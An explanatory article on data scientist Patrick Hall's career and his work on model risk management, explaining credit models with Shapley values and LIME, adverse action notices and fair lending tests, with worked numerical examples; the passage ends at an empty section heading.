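# Patrick Hall on responsible machine learning and AI risk management

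## Patrick Hall's career and the problem he works on

Patrick Hall is a data scientist who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business in Washington, DC. His field is machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule, called a model, from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Hall writes about what happens when organisations use models to decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care. A model can predict well on average and still treat one group of applicants worse than another, or make errors for months before anyone notices. He asks what an organisation should know about a model before relying on it for such decisions, and who should check it.

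Much of his answer comes from banking, where supervisors have long expected lenders to document their models, have them tested independently, and monitor them once they are in use. Bankers call this model risk management. Hall has tried to bring it to other industries as a consultant and teacher, as lead author of the 2023 book *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, and in research for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

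### From software vendor to law firm

Hall studied mathematics, spent a year on a doctorate in computational chemistry, and took a master's degree in analytics in 2012. He then joined SAS Institute, a large maker of statistical software, where he worked on its data mining package and advised corporate customers. In 2016, the year he left, he published two articles, listed in his *Curriculum vitae* as *The Preoccupation with Test Error in Applied Machine Learning* and *Predictive Modeling: Striking a Balance Between Accuracy and Interpretability*. Their titles already contain his main complaint about his profession.

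His next employer, H2O.ai, sold software called Driverless AI that builds models largely automatically. Hall first wrote prototypes for it. Then, as a senior director, he designed the parts that explain a model's predictions, look for its bugs and test it for discrimination. His GW School of Business profile describes the result as one of the first commercial applications of its kind in the world. He also led technical sales of these tools to US financial firms, and he is a named inventor on two patents titled "Model interpretation".

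In 2019 Hall and the lawyer Andrew Burt founded BNH.AI, a law firm that took only AI and analytics work. The name is short for "Burt and Hall", according to VentureBeat's *bnh.ai is a new law firm focusing only on AI*. Burt reasoned that a lawyer who cannot examine a model cannot say much about its legal risks, so lawyers and data scientists should work on the same cases. Washington suited the plan because its rules let non-lawyers co-own a law firm, as Brenda Leong, a partner at BNH.AI, told Murph (2022) in *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE*. When the firm officially opened in March 2020, Hall was still head of product at H2O.ai and Burt was still chief legal officer of the data governance company Immuta, according to BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020). Hall left H2O.ai later that year.

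BNH.AI audited clients' models and did red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. It helped clients prepare for and respond to AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. It also gave legal guidance, for instance on adverse action notices, the letters in which US lenders must tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. Lenders will have trouble writing these letters truthfully if they cannot explain how their models reached a score.

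Hall left in 2023. The firm changed its name to Luminos.Law. Andrews reported in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law* that ZwillGen, a Washington technology law firm, bought it in a deal that closed on 31 December 2024. ZwillGen turned it into its AI division. Burt had by then moved to LuminosAI, a software company that automates the kind of assessment the law firm did by hand. In *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package*, Burt (2026) gives as the reason that the firm could supply only so much manual expertise and clients had more models than it could look at. In March 2026, LuminosAI and ZwillGen began selling a joint package of AI policies, vendor checks and incident response plans.

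In 2023 Hall started HallResearch.ai, a small consultancy that audits machine learning systems for consumer finance and technology companies and trains their staff. That year he also took a regular teaching post at George Washington University, where he had taught part-time since 2015. His courses there include an introduction to responsible machine learning and a class on data ethics. In November 2025 the GW School of Business (2025) appointed him its first Chief AI Officer. The job, as the school described it, is more modest than the title suggests. He is to take stock of AI work across the school, lead discussion of principles for responsible use, and pass on colleagues' views about a possible AI award.

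He also sits on the board of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures inspired by the records regulators keep of transport accidents. He joined in 2021 and was board president in late 2025. The database's *About* page still listed him as one of three voting members in July 2026.

Hall has made his living from the subject he writes about. While he was publishing on how to explain models, he worked for a vendor of explanation tools and helped sell them. He is now principal scientist of a consultancy he founded, which sells companies advice on AI risk, and he works with other advisory firms in fair lending and AI risk. He stands to gain when organisations decide they need more audits and advice. This is a reason to look for support for his arguments from people without a similar financial interest, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

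### A model that predicts default

For example, a bank might want to predict which of its credit card customers will default next month, meaning they will miss a payment they owe. It has records of 10,000 past customers. Each record contains inputs, such as the credit limit, recent bills and how late the last few payments were, and the outcome, which is whether the customer defaulted. The bank randomly sets aside 2,000 records as test data. The software builds the model from the other 8,000, which are the training data. Because the test records aren't used to build the model, the bank can use them afterwards to check how well it predicts defaults among new customers. In this example, one customer in five defaulted in each set.

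A decision tree is a model made of yes-or-no questions. The software tries many questions on the training data and keeps the one that best separates the defaulters from everyone else. For example, the best question might be whether the latest payment was two or more months late. Of the 8,000 training customers, 1,600 were that late, and 960 of them (60%) defaulted. Of the other 6,400, 640 (10%) defaulted. A tree with only this question gives every new customer a default probability of either 60% or 10%. Further questions under each answer would divide the customers into smaller groups.

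If the bank treats any probability above 50% as a predicted default, and the test customers behave like the training customers, the model will flag 400 of the 2,000 test customers. Of those, 240 will default and 160 would have paid. It will miss another 160 customers who default, for a total of 320 mistakes, or a prediction error of 16%. Predicting that nobody would default would give an error of 20%, so 16% is less impressive than it sounds. The figure also counts the 160 reliable customers whom the bank may cut off and the 160 bad debts equally, as if both kinds of mistake did the same harm to the same people.

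A tree with too many questions can put nearly every training customer on their own branch and reproduce the training outcomes perfectly. It has then fitted chance patterns in the training data, so its error on the test data rises. Modellers hold back test data to detect this.

Lenders who want lower error often use a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In symbols,

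F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x)

where x stands for one customer's inputs, F_{m−1} is the prediction so far, h_m is the new tree, and η is a small step size, say 0.1. The process starts by giving everybody the average, 0.20. The customers with a late payment actually default at a rate of 0.60, so the prediction for them is too low by 0.40 on average; for the rest it is too high by 0.10. The first tree captures these two corrections and the software applies a tenth of each, which moves the predictions to 0.24 and 0.19. The second tree works on the error that remains. It may ask about the credit limit instead, if that question now removes more error than the one about late payments. The software repeats this several hundred times. (Real default models usually do the adding on the scale of log-odds, which keeps the final probability between 0 and 1. The mechanism is the same.)

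With 500 trees of three questions each, the software calculates a customer's score by adding 500 numbers, based on 1,500 yes-or-no answers. Each answer is easy to read, but no loan officer can look at all of them and see why this customer scored 0.31, or what would have lowered the score, because payment history may appear in hundreds of trees, each time in combination with something else. A model like this is called a black box because the path from inputs to output is too complex for a person to follow directly. The tree with one question is an interpretable model, which anyone can follow, though it may predict less well.

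Whichever model the bank picks, the test data also can't show what will happen if unemployment doubles or if another department uses the model to screen mortgage applicants, because the test records came from the same source as the training records.

### Where model risk management comes from

Bank supervisors were dealing with such problems in the 1990s. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and issued a bulletin on testing models in 2000. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve extended this guidance to the whole life of a model, from design to daily use. The 2011 document is known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it.

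The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the possibility of "adverse consequences" from decisions based on model results that are "incorrect or misused". Results may be incorrect because the model contains a fundamental error, such as a coding mistake or unsuitable data. A sound model may also be misused if the bank applies it to something it wasn't built for, as the mortgage department does in the example. The full text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds that a bank can drift into misusing a model simply because markets or customers change.

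The main remedy in the 2011 guidance is "effective challenge," in which objective, informed people examine the model critically, find its limitations, and get it changed. The supervisors named three conditions for this to work: incentives, competence, and influence. Challengers have stronger incentives when they are separate from the developers and their pay does not depend on the model's approval. They need competence to follow the mathematics, and influence because management could otherwise ignore a correct criticism. In the example, a junior analyst who reports to the head of card lending might see that the default model rests on data from a boom but lack the influence to get it changed.

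The Federal Reserve and OCC were sceptical about leaving this job to the people who use the model. They observed that business managers do question models, but less readily when the output favours them. A lending manager whose bonus grows with the number of approved accounts has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many. The supervisors therefore wanted staff with no stake in the result to assess the design, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened, with a review of each model at least once a year. Models bought from vendors were to go through the same process.

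The 2011 text lists only harms to the bank: financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to its reputation. It takes account of the 160 reliable customers whom the default model flags by mistake only to the extent that their treatment harms the bank. This gap matters for Hall's work because anyone who wants to use model risk management to protect applicants, patients or job seekers has to add that purpose.

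On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. Most of the other changes loosen the guidance. Model risk now means only "adverse financial consequences". The yearly review is gone, and the timing of tests may vary with the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. Hall and his co-authors published their book in 2023, when the older, stricter guidance still applied.

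The new guidance would cover the default model because it applies to traditional predictive AI models. A chatbot that discussed the decision with the customer would not be covered, because the agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. In November, the OCC (2026) partly addressed this gap with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The framework suggests that banks might apply stronger controls where a system's failure would do more damage. But as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, it creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

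## Why explaining a model does not make it trustworthy

The kind of software Hall built at H2O.ai can describe what even the 500-tree default model does, for instance by listing the inputs that raised one customer's score the most. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) warn that a model may still be bad even when an explanation helps people understand it.

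Hall and colleagues regard interpretability as a matter of degree, so they count restricted versions of black-box models as interpretable, along with linear models, decision trees and sets of rules. A post-hoc explanation is an analysis, made after training, of the model's general behaviour or of a single prediction. Understanding means knowing how the model works. In a phrase they borrow, an explanation is good when people "can no longer keep asking why". They do not formally define trust, but they use the word for confidence in a model's workings and predictions, which they think should come from tests for errors and discrimination.

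People can trust a model without understanding it. Banks used neural networks to detect fraud years before anyone could reliably explain them, and trusted them because they worked.

Hall and colleagues trained a gradient boosting machine on public records of credit card customers and called it explainable but probably untrustworthy. They calculated its Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, and found that PAY_0, the status of the customer's latest payment, dominated. When they compared the predictions with what happened, they found that the model often wrongly predicted default if the latest payment was two or more months late, and often missed defaults if that payment was on time or one month late.

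The Shapley values alone could not have exposed these errors, because they describe predictions and contain no information about outcomes. The errors don't quite prove that the model gives PAY_0 too much weight, though. Even a model that correctly gives a group of customers a 10% risk of default will be far off for the one in ten who defaults. A second model that relied less on PAY_0 and predicted better would prove it, but Hall and colleagues don't provide one.

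They offer four guidelines:

1. Use explanations to enable understanding. An explanation that people find acceptable tends to raise their trust as a side effect, whether or not the model has earned it. Tests for errors and discrimination are a better basis for trust.
2. Learn how people abuse explanations. A company can use a harmless-looking explanation as cover for a harmful model, which critics call fairwashing. Explanations can also help attackers copy a model or extract private training data.
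3. Check surrogate models against direct explanations. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, and the imitation is usually rough.
4. Use highly interpretable models for decisions that can change lives or carry high stakes for an organisation. Black boxes are hard to explain and can behave in surprising ways, and people need grounds on which to appeal when a decision is wrong. Hall and colleagues mention Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State who in 2016 had to contest a parole decision without knowing how the model behind it worked.

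### How Shapley values divide a prediction

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the default model has only two inputs, repayment status and bill amount. Its average prediction is 0.20, but for one customer it predicts 0.70. The Shapley value divides the difference of 0.50 between the two inputs. If the software uses this customer's repayment status and averages over other people's bills, the prediction is 0.50. If it uses this customer's bill and averages over other people's repayment statuses, the prediction is 0.30.

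Adding repayment status first raises the prediction by 0.30, and the bill then adds 0.20. In the other order, the bill adds 0.10 and repayment status adds 0.40. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders: 0.35 for repayment status and 0.15 for the bill, which sum to 0.50. For P inputs, the value for input j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] · [ g(S ∪ {j}) − g(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out j, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and g(S) is the software's prediction when given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

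In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) recommends Shapley values because only they both add up to the full difference between a prediction and the average and never give an input a lower value when a change to the model makes that input contribute more. With 20 inputs, the formula covers more than half a million combinations of the other inputs for each input. Tree SHAP, a version for tree models, avoids most of this work by using the structure of the trees.

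But Shapley values that add up exactly can still leave out how the model works. In the example, repayment status raises the prediction by 0.30 on its own and the bill raises it by 0.10, with a further 0.10 only when both are bad. The formula splits this joint effect equally. A second model in which repayment status always adds 0.35 and the bill always adds 0.15 would give the customer the same prediction and the same Shapley values. With an ordinary bill, the customer would score 0.50 under the first model and 0.55 under the second. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.52, an ordinary bill would get the customer a loan only under the first model, and the Shapley values don't show this difference.

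### Simple imitations of complex models

A surrogate model gives a different kind of explanation. For example, an analyst can fit one small decision tree to the predictions of the 500 trees and read it as a flow chart of roughly how they behave. Hall warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that such a tree represents the original model, so users should always measure how well it fits.

To try the method where they knew the answer, Hall and colleagues made up data in which the outcome is 1 if

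X1 · X4 + |X8| · X9² ≥ 0.42

and 0 otherwise. They then switched about 15% of the outcomes at random. They trained a gradient boosting machine on these data and fitted a surrogate tree to its predictions. The tree suggested that X9 acts in combination with other inputs when it lies between about −1 and 1. As a check, they varied X9 in the gradient boosting machine itself and plotted how the prediction changed, both on average and for individual cases. In the same range the individual curves departed from the average, a sign that the effect of X9 depends on other inputs. This fits the formula, since X9² is small near zero and the other inputs then matter more. With real credit data nobody knows the formula, so a lender can check only whether the methods agree with each other.

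Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) use a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single case x. The software generates or samples similar cases, gives more weight to the closest, and looks for the simple model h that minimises

L(g, h, π_x) + Ω(h)

L measures how badly h matches the complex model g, π_x denotes the weights, and Ω penalizes complexity. Usually h is a linear model.

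Hall and colleagues fitted a local linear model of this sort to credit card customers whose latest payment was at least two months late. Its R-squared was 0.73, meaning it reproduced 73% of the variation in the predictions, and they considered this good enough for reasoning about risky customers as a group. The test was easy because the model they were imitating was a simple decision tree. Hall had earlier tried LIME on a gradient boosting machine trained on the made-up data. LIME's R-squared was 0.72 around a low prediction, 0.57 around a middling one and 0.40 around a high one. In the middling case, LIME predicted 0.47 where the real model gave 0.30. In the high case, it attributed the most influence to an input that was pure noise, whereas Tree SHAP attributed very little to that input. If credit models behave similarly, LIME will do worst for the applicants with the highest predicted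 risk, the ones a lender refuses.

LIME is also open to manipulation. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects LIME's artificial cases and treats them fairly while it discriminates against real applicants. Hall and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which such attacks fooled both LIME and a Shapley method.

### Models that people can follow

The fourth guideline avoids some of these problems by starting with a simpler or more restricted model. One restriction is a monotonic constraint, which lets the prediction move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, the training data might contain a few customers who were four months late and all paid. An ordinary gradient boosting machine could then predict less risk at four months than at two. Under the constraint, the software rejects any question in a tree that would give the later payers a lower prediction, and it keeps the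 predictions from questions further down the tree within limits set by the earlier ones. Every tree obeys the constraint, so their sum does too. Applicants then know that paying sooner will never count against them, although the model still contains hundreds of trees.

An explainable boosting machine is easier to read. It calculates

score = β + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

where β is a constant, each f_j is a curve for one input, and a small number of f_jk terms cover pairs of inputs. The software builds the curves from many small trees, but each tree uses only one input or one pair. It can therefore add up all the trees for repayment status and draw them as a single graph, on which anyone can look up what a two-month delay adds.

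In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* (2020), Hall, Gill, Schmidt and Kim Montgomery tested how much such restrictions reduce accuracy. They compared a gradient boosting machine with a monotonic version, and a neural network with an "explainable" one that adds up several small networks whose outputs a person can plot. They used simulated data and 200,000 US mortgages from 2018. For the mortgages, the models predicted which loans cost at least 1.5 percentage points more per year than similar loans. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

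| Model | Made-up data | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Monotonic gradient boosting machine | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Neural network | 0.850 | 0.871 |
| Explainable neural network | 0.851 | 0.868 |

The restrictions lowered the AUC by at most 0.014. On the mortgage data, the explainable network's AUC was 0.040 higher than the unrestricted gradient boosting machine's, although the team thought their data preparation put the tree models at a disadvantage.

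They then explained only the restricted models. They plotted predictions to confirm that risk rose with a borrower's debts relative to income, as the monotonic constraint required, and used Shapley values to show what drove individual predictions. The Shapley values also showed that the monotonic model relied heavily, perhaps too heavily, on the size of the loan relative to the property's value and made little use of income. This is a good argument for Hall's position that people should use interpretable models and post-hoc explanations together, because the constraints made the model easier to predict but the possible fault was found only by explaining it.

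### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining them. She says no explanation can be completely faithful to a black box, because one that reproduced everything the black box calculates would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when.

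An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in such data, so the simple model may use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal record.

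Rudin also disputes that high-stakes decisions need black boxes to be accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules using age, sex and the number of earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. She gained more by interpreting the results and correcting mistakes in the data. She suggests that governments could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

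Hall agrees with much of this. His fourth guideline recommends interpretable models for the same kinds of decision and cites Rudin's paper. The 2020 results also support her on accuracy. Hall and Rudin differ over what counts as interpretable. Hall includes monotonic gradient boosting machines, while Rudin puts models with such constraints at the "lightly constrained" end of a spectrum, far from models that show how all the inputs work together. Her description seems better for an applicant, who can learn from a constraint which direction an input moves the result, but not how much the input matters.

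Hall and Rudin also disagree about whether explanations are worth having. Rudin's objection that explanations are unfaithful to the model is strongest against surrogate models such as ProPublica's. Shapley values are calculated from the model itself and add up exactly to its prediction. But the two models with identical Shapley values show how much these values can omit, and Rudin's proposed term, "summaries of predictions", suits them well. Hall can reply that summaries are useful, and lenders particularly need them.

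### Reasons for refusing credit

Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 introduced the duty to send adverse action notices. Lenders must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. The requirement is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct an error in their records. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), a notice may give no more than four reasons.

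Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give their true reasons for denying credit. Under its official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew the statement in 2025 along with other guidance, and in 2026 it removed a test for unintended discrimination from the regulation, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

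Even with an interpretable model, a lender must decide which reasons to give a refused applicant. An explainable boosting machine with 20 inputs produces at least 20 contributions, and the lender needs a rule for choosing up to four. Hall proposed ranking the inputs by their Shapley values. He tried this with a monotonic gradient boosting machine on a customer whose predicted risk was higher than that of 90% of the others. The top three reasons were that the latest payment was two months late, the fourth most recent was also two months late, and the third most recent payment was zero. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo developed a related procedure that compares the refused applicant with an approved profile instead of the average customer.

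Joint effects can make this ranking misleading. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history who is using most of the available credit. Together these two factors raise the score by 4 points on the log-odds scale, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a letter that gives two reasons will name the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything in the letter. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem in general. When either of two faults is enough for a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so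 this ranking would give both faults zero.

The leading reason for a refusal also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated refused applicants and compared each with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 most similar applicants instead of a random 50 changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula while keeping the same comparison group changed it for only about 7%. One simulated applicant had recently missed payments and was using 53% of the available credit. The missed payments ranked first in the comparison with the random sample, but credit use ranked first in the comparison with people with similar payment histories, who used 27% of their credit on average. The official interpretation permits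 comparisons with people who narrowly passed and with all applicants, so a lender has some freedom to choose which reason ranks first.

A further difficulty is that Shapley values can give credit to inputs that a model never used for the customer in question, as Hall and colleagues show with a single decision tree. This happens because the method also calculates what the tree would predict without the customer's other data, which involves other branches. Hall and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it should keep the reasons stable across similar models. But the official interpretation requires reasons to relate only to factors "actually scored", and a lender might struggle to defend a reason from a branch the applicant never reached.

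A lender can therefore use Shapley values to find candidate reasons for the letter, but it still has to justify its choice of comparison group and how it handles joint effects.

Regulators can't just measure which explanation is most faithful, because an examiner's choice of measure partly decides the result. Shanklin and colleagues show that three common measures of faithfulness can each contradict the others about which of two explanations is better. One measure keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the answer changes. If either of two faults is enough for a refusal, a refusal letter that names only one of them does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

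It is also unclear how much the letters help applicants. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that some analysts think consumers can rarely act on the letters and that they have little practical value. The two 2026 papers examine how to choose and judge the reasons, but neither tested letters on applicants. However, the 2023 paper reports that the duty to explain has strongly shaped how lenders use algorithms. The main benefit of that duty may therefore come before anyone applies for a loan, when a lender decides against a model because it could not explain the model's refusals.

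## Managing the risks of a model in use

A lender's model can harm customers once it is in use, even if the lender understands it, has tested it on held-out data and writes truthful refusal letters. *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (Hall, Curtis and Pandey, 2023) sets out what else the lender should do. The book, written for data scientists, maps its advice onto NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and combines technical tests with rules about who checks a model, who can stop it and who is accountable for its failures.

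Hall and his co-authors distinguish a model's performance in silico, on stored test data, from its performance in vivo, after deployment among people. In *Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Safety and Performance*, the book's third chapter, they write that a good AUC on test data reveals almost nothing about discrimination, privacy or security. Problems in these areas often cause systems to fail in use.

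The opening chapter, *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, illustrates the argument with Zillow, a US property website that began buying and reselling homes in 2018. At first, local estate agents priced each home, Zillow combined their figures with its algorithm's estimate, and a team of experts vetted every offer. Zillow soon dropped these checks to make offers faster. In 2021 it was buying nearly 10,000 homes a quarter. That November it wrote down the value of its unsold homes by more than $500 million and announced that it would lay off about 2,000 people.

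Hall and his co-authors think the loss of human review was probably a factor, but they admit they don't know how Zillow governed its algorithm. The pandemic, labour shortages and an overheated market also contributed. The case is good evidence that a company can lose money very quickly by acting on a model's output at scale, but weaker evidence that model risk management would have prevented Zillow's losses, because the chapter doesn't compare companies that practise it with companies that don't.

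### One credit model from inventory to appeal

Suppose the bank wants to use its 500-tree default model to decide whose credit to cut. It first enters the model in an inventory, a database that lists every model in use, how many customers each affects and who is responsible for it.

The bank then ranks its models by materiality, the probability of a harm multiplied by the likely loss. If the default model has a 5% chance each year of a failure costing $10 million, its materiality is $500,000. A model that decides who receives a newsletter might have a 20% chance of a failure costing $50,000, which gives $10,000. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the default model. The probabilities are guesses, though. The bank will also rank the default model too low if it counts only its own losses, as the 2011 guidance does.

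Next, the developers fill in a standard document with their names, the source of the data, the intended uses, the potential harms and the test results. If the mortgage department later uses the model, anyone can see from the document that this is not an intended use. These documents can run to hundreds of pages for important models, so Hall and his co-authors suggest shorter formats for small companies.

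People who did not build the model then try to find faults in it, and auditors check separately whether the bank followed the law and its own procedures. In *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, a 2023 interview with the software company Fiddler, Hall says the largest banks put one executive in charge of model risk, with a large staff and budget. This executive earns bonuses when the models work well and may lose the job when they don't. The board hires and fires the executive, who therefore does not depend on the managers who want the model released.

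The technical tests include several ways of looking for bugs:

- **Residual analysis** looks for groups of customers in which the model's errors cluster. Hall and colleagues used it to find the errors around the latest payment in their own credit model.
- **Sensitivity analysis** changes the inputs and watches the predictions. The book's chapter on debugging credit models alters the data to imitate a recession, which ordinary test data may not contain.
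- **Benchmark models** are simpler models for comparison. If a small tree is right about a group of customers and the 500 trees are wrong, the developers should find out why.

Security reviewers consider attacks on the model's integrity, such as data poisoning and evasion; attacks on confidentiality, such as theft of training data or of the model itself; and denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable. One of the book's simplest precautions is to take away the developers' permission to release the model as the release date approaches and leave the final decision to testers, lawyers or managers.

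The bank monitors the model from its release until its retirement. Suppose 20% of customers in the training data had a late payment, and the share among current customers rises to 35%. The inputs have drifted, so the bank should check whether the predictions are still accurate. This is harder for customers whose credit it has already cut, because it can't observe whether they would have repaid the money it didn't lend them.

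Finally, customers need a way to appeal a model's decisions. In the Fiddler interview, Hall says this is probably the most important way to make an AI system accountable. The company explains how it reached a decision and gives people a timely way to challenge the data or the logic. But an appeal only helps customers who know something went wrong. People may not notice if a model treats their whole group worse, so the company must test for that itself.

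### Comparing approval rates

Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues (2021) define two legal terms for discrimination in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It is always illegal in US lending, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral-looking rule or model to everyone, but it gives worse outcomes to a protected group. Under the traditional standard, this can be lawful if the lender shows that the rule serves a business necessity and that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

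A common measure of disparate impact is the adverse impact ratio:

AIR = favourable rate in the protected group / favourable rate in the comparison group

Suppose a lender approves 420 of 1,000 applicants from a protected group and 600 of 1,000 from the comparison group. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, below the customary threshold of 0.80, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring. To reach the threshold, the lender would have to approve 480 applicants from the protected group instead of 420.

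The ratio should be accompanied by a test of statistical significance. Approving 4 of 10 applicants from one group and 6 of 10 from another gives an even lower ratio, 0.67, but a difference of two applicants could easily be chance. With the same approval rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The ratio can also hide a disparity when nearly everyone is approved. Approval rates of 96% and 99% give a ratio of 0.97, which looks acceptable, although applicants in the first group are four times as likely to be refused.

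For this reason, analysts also report the marginal effect, the difference between the approval rates (18 percentage points in the main example). For scores or interest rates, they use the standardized mean difference, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation.

*A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* applied these measures to its two restricted mortgage models. The favourable outcome was a prediction that the loan would not be high-priced. A false alarm was a prediction of a high-priced loan for a borrower who did not have one.

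| Measure | Monotonic gradient boosting machine | Explainable neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AIR, Black to white borrowers | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| AIR, women to men | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| False alarms, Black borrowers | 31.5% | 29.5% |
| False alarms, white borrowers | 15.0% | 12.0% |

Both models have ratios below 0.80 for Black borrowers, so a model that people can understand may still produce a large disparity. The neural network was more accurate but had the lower ratio. It also raised fewer false alarms about Black borrowers, but false alarms about white borrowers fell by a larger proportion, so the relative gap grew. Whether the network is fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is judged by Black borrowers' error rate alone or by comparison with white borrowers.

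Hall, Cox and colleagues found that US courts and regulators have mostly compared favourable outcomes across groups, while academic researchers have focused on error rates. These standards can conflict. For example, a model might approve 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whatever their group. If 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay, it approves 76% of the first group and 55% of the second. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but its adverse impact ratio is 0.72. A lender that chose its model by error rates alone might do worse on the traditional legal measures.

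Group averages can also miss unfair treatment of individuals. In a worked example for a credit model, Hall (2019) recommends combining these tests with constrained models, which can't treat similar people too differently.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender with a ratio of 0.70 can't raise it by adding points to the disadvantaged group's scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids using protected characteristics in a lending decision, arguably even to make the decision fairer. Hall, Cox and colleagues therefore doubt that lenders can use many methods from fairness research, such as algorithms that use group membership in training. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, noted that regulators had not said whether or how lenders should apply this research to credit models.

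Hall, Cox and colleagues prefer to search among models that don't use protected characteristics as inputs. The software trains many versions with different inputs and settings. The lender then measures each version's accuracy and adverse impact ratio, using race or sex only for this test. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders aren't allowed to collect applicants' race, so they usually have to estimate it. Explanations can speed up the search by identifying inputs that contribute little to accuracy but much to the disparity.

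For example, the original model might have an AUC of 0.800 and a ratio of 0.70. Without one such input, the AUC might fall to 0.798 and the ratio rise to 0.79. Another version might reach a ratio of 0.90 but an AUC of only 0.760. The first alternative loses almost no accuracy, so keeping the original would be hard to defend. The second requires a judgement about how much accuracy to give up.

Hall, Cox and colleagues searched for alternative versions of a realistic lending model and found several with less disparate impact and similar performance. This is promising, but one example can't establish how often such versions exist. Some of the team worked for a lender or for firms in the fair lending business, and a provisional patent covers technology behind the search. A lender should confirm its choice on fresh data, because if it tries hundreds of versions and picks the best on one test set,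 part of the improvement will be luck.

### The law on disparate impact in late 2026

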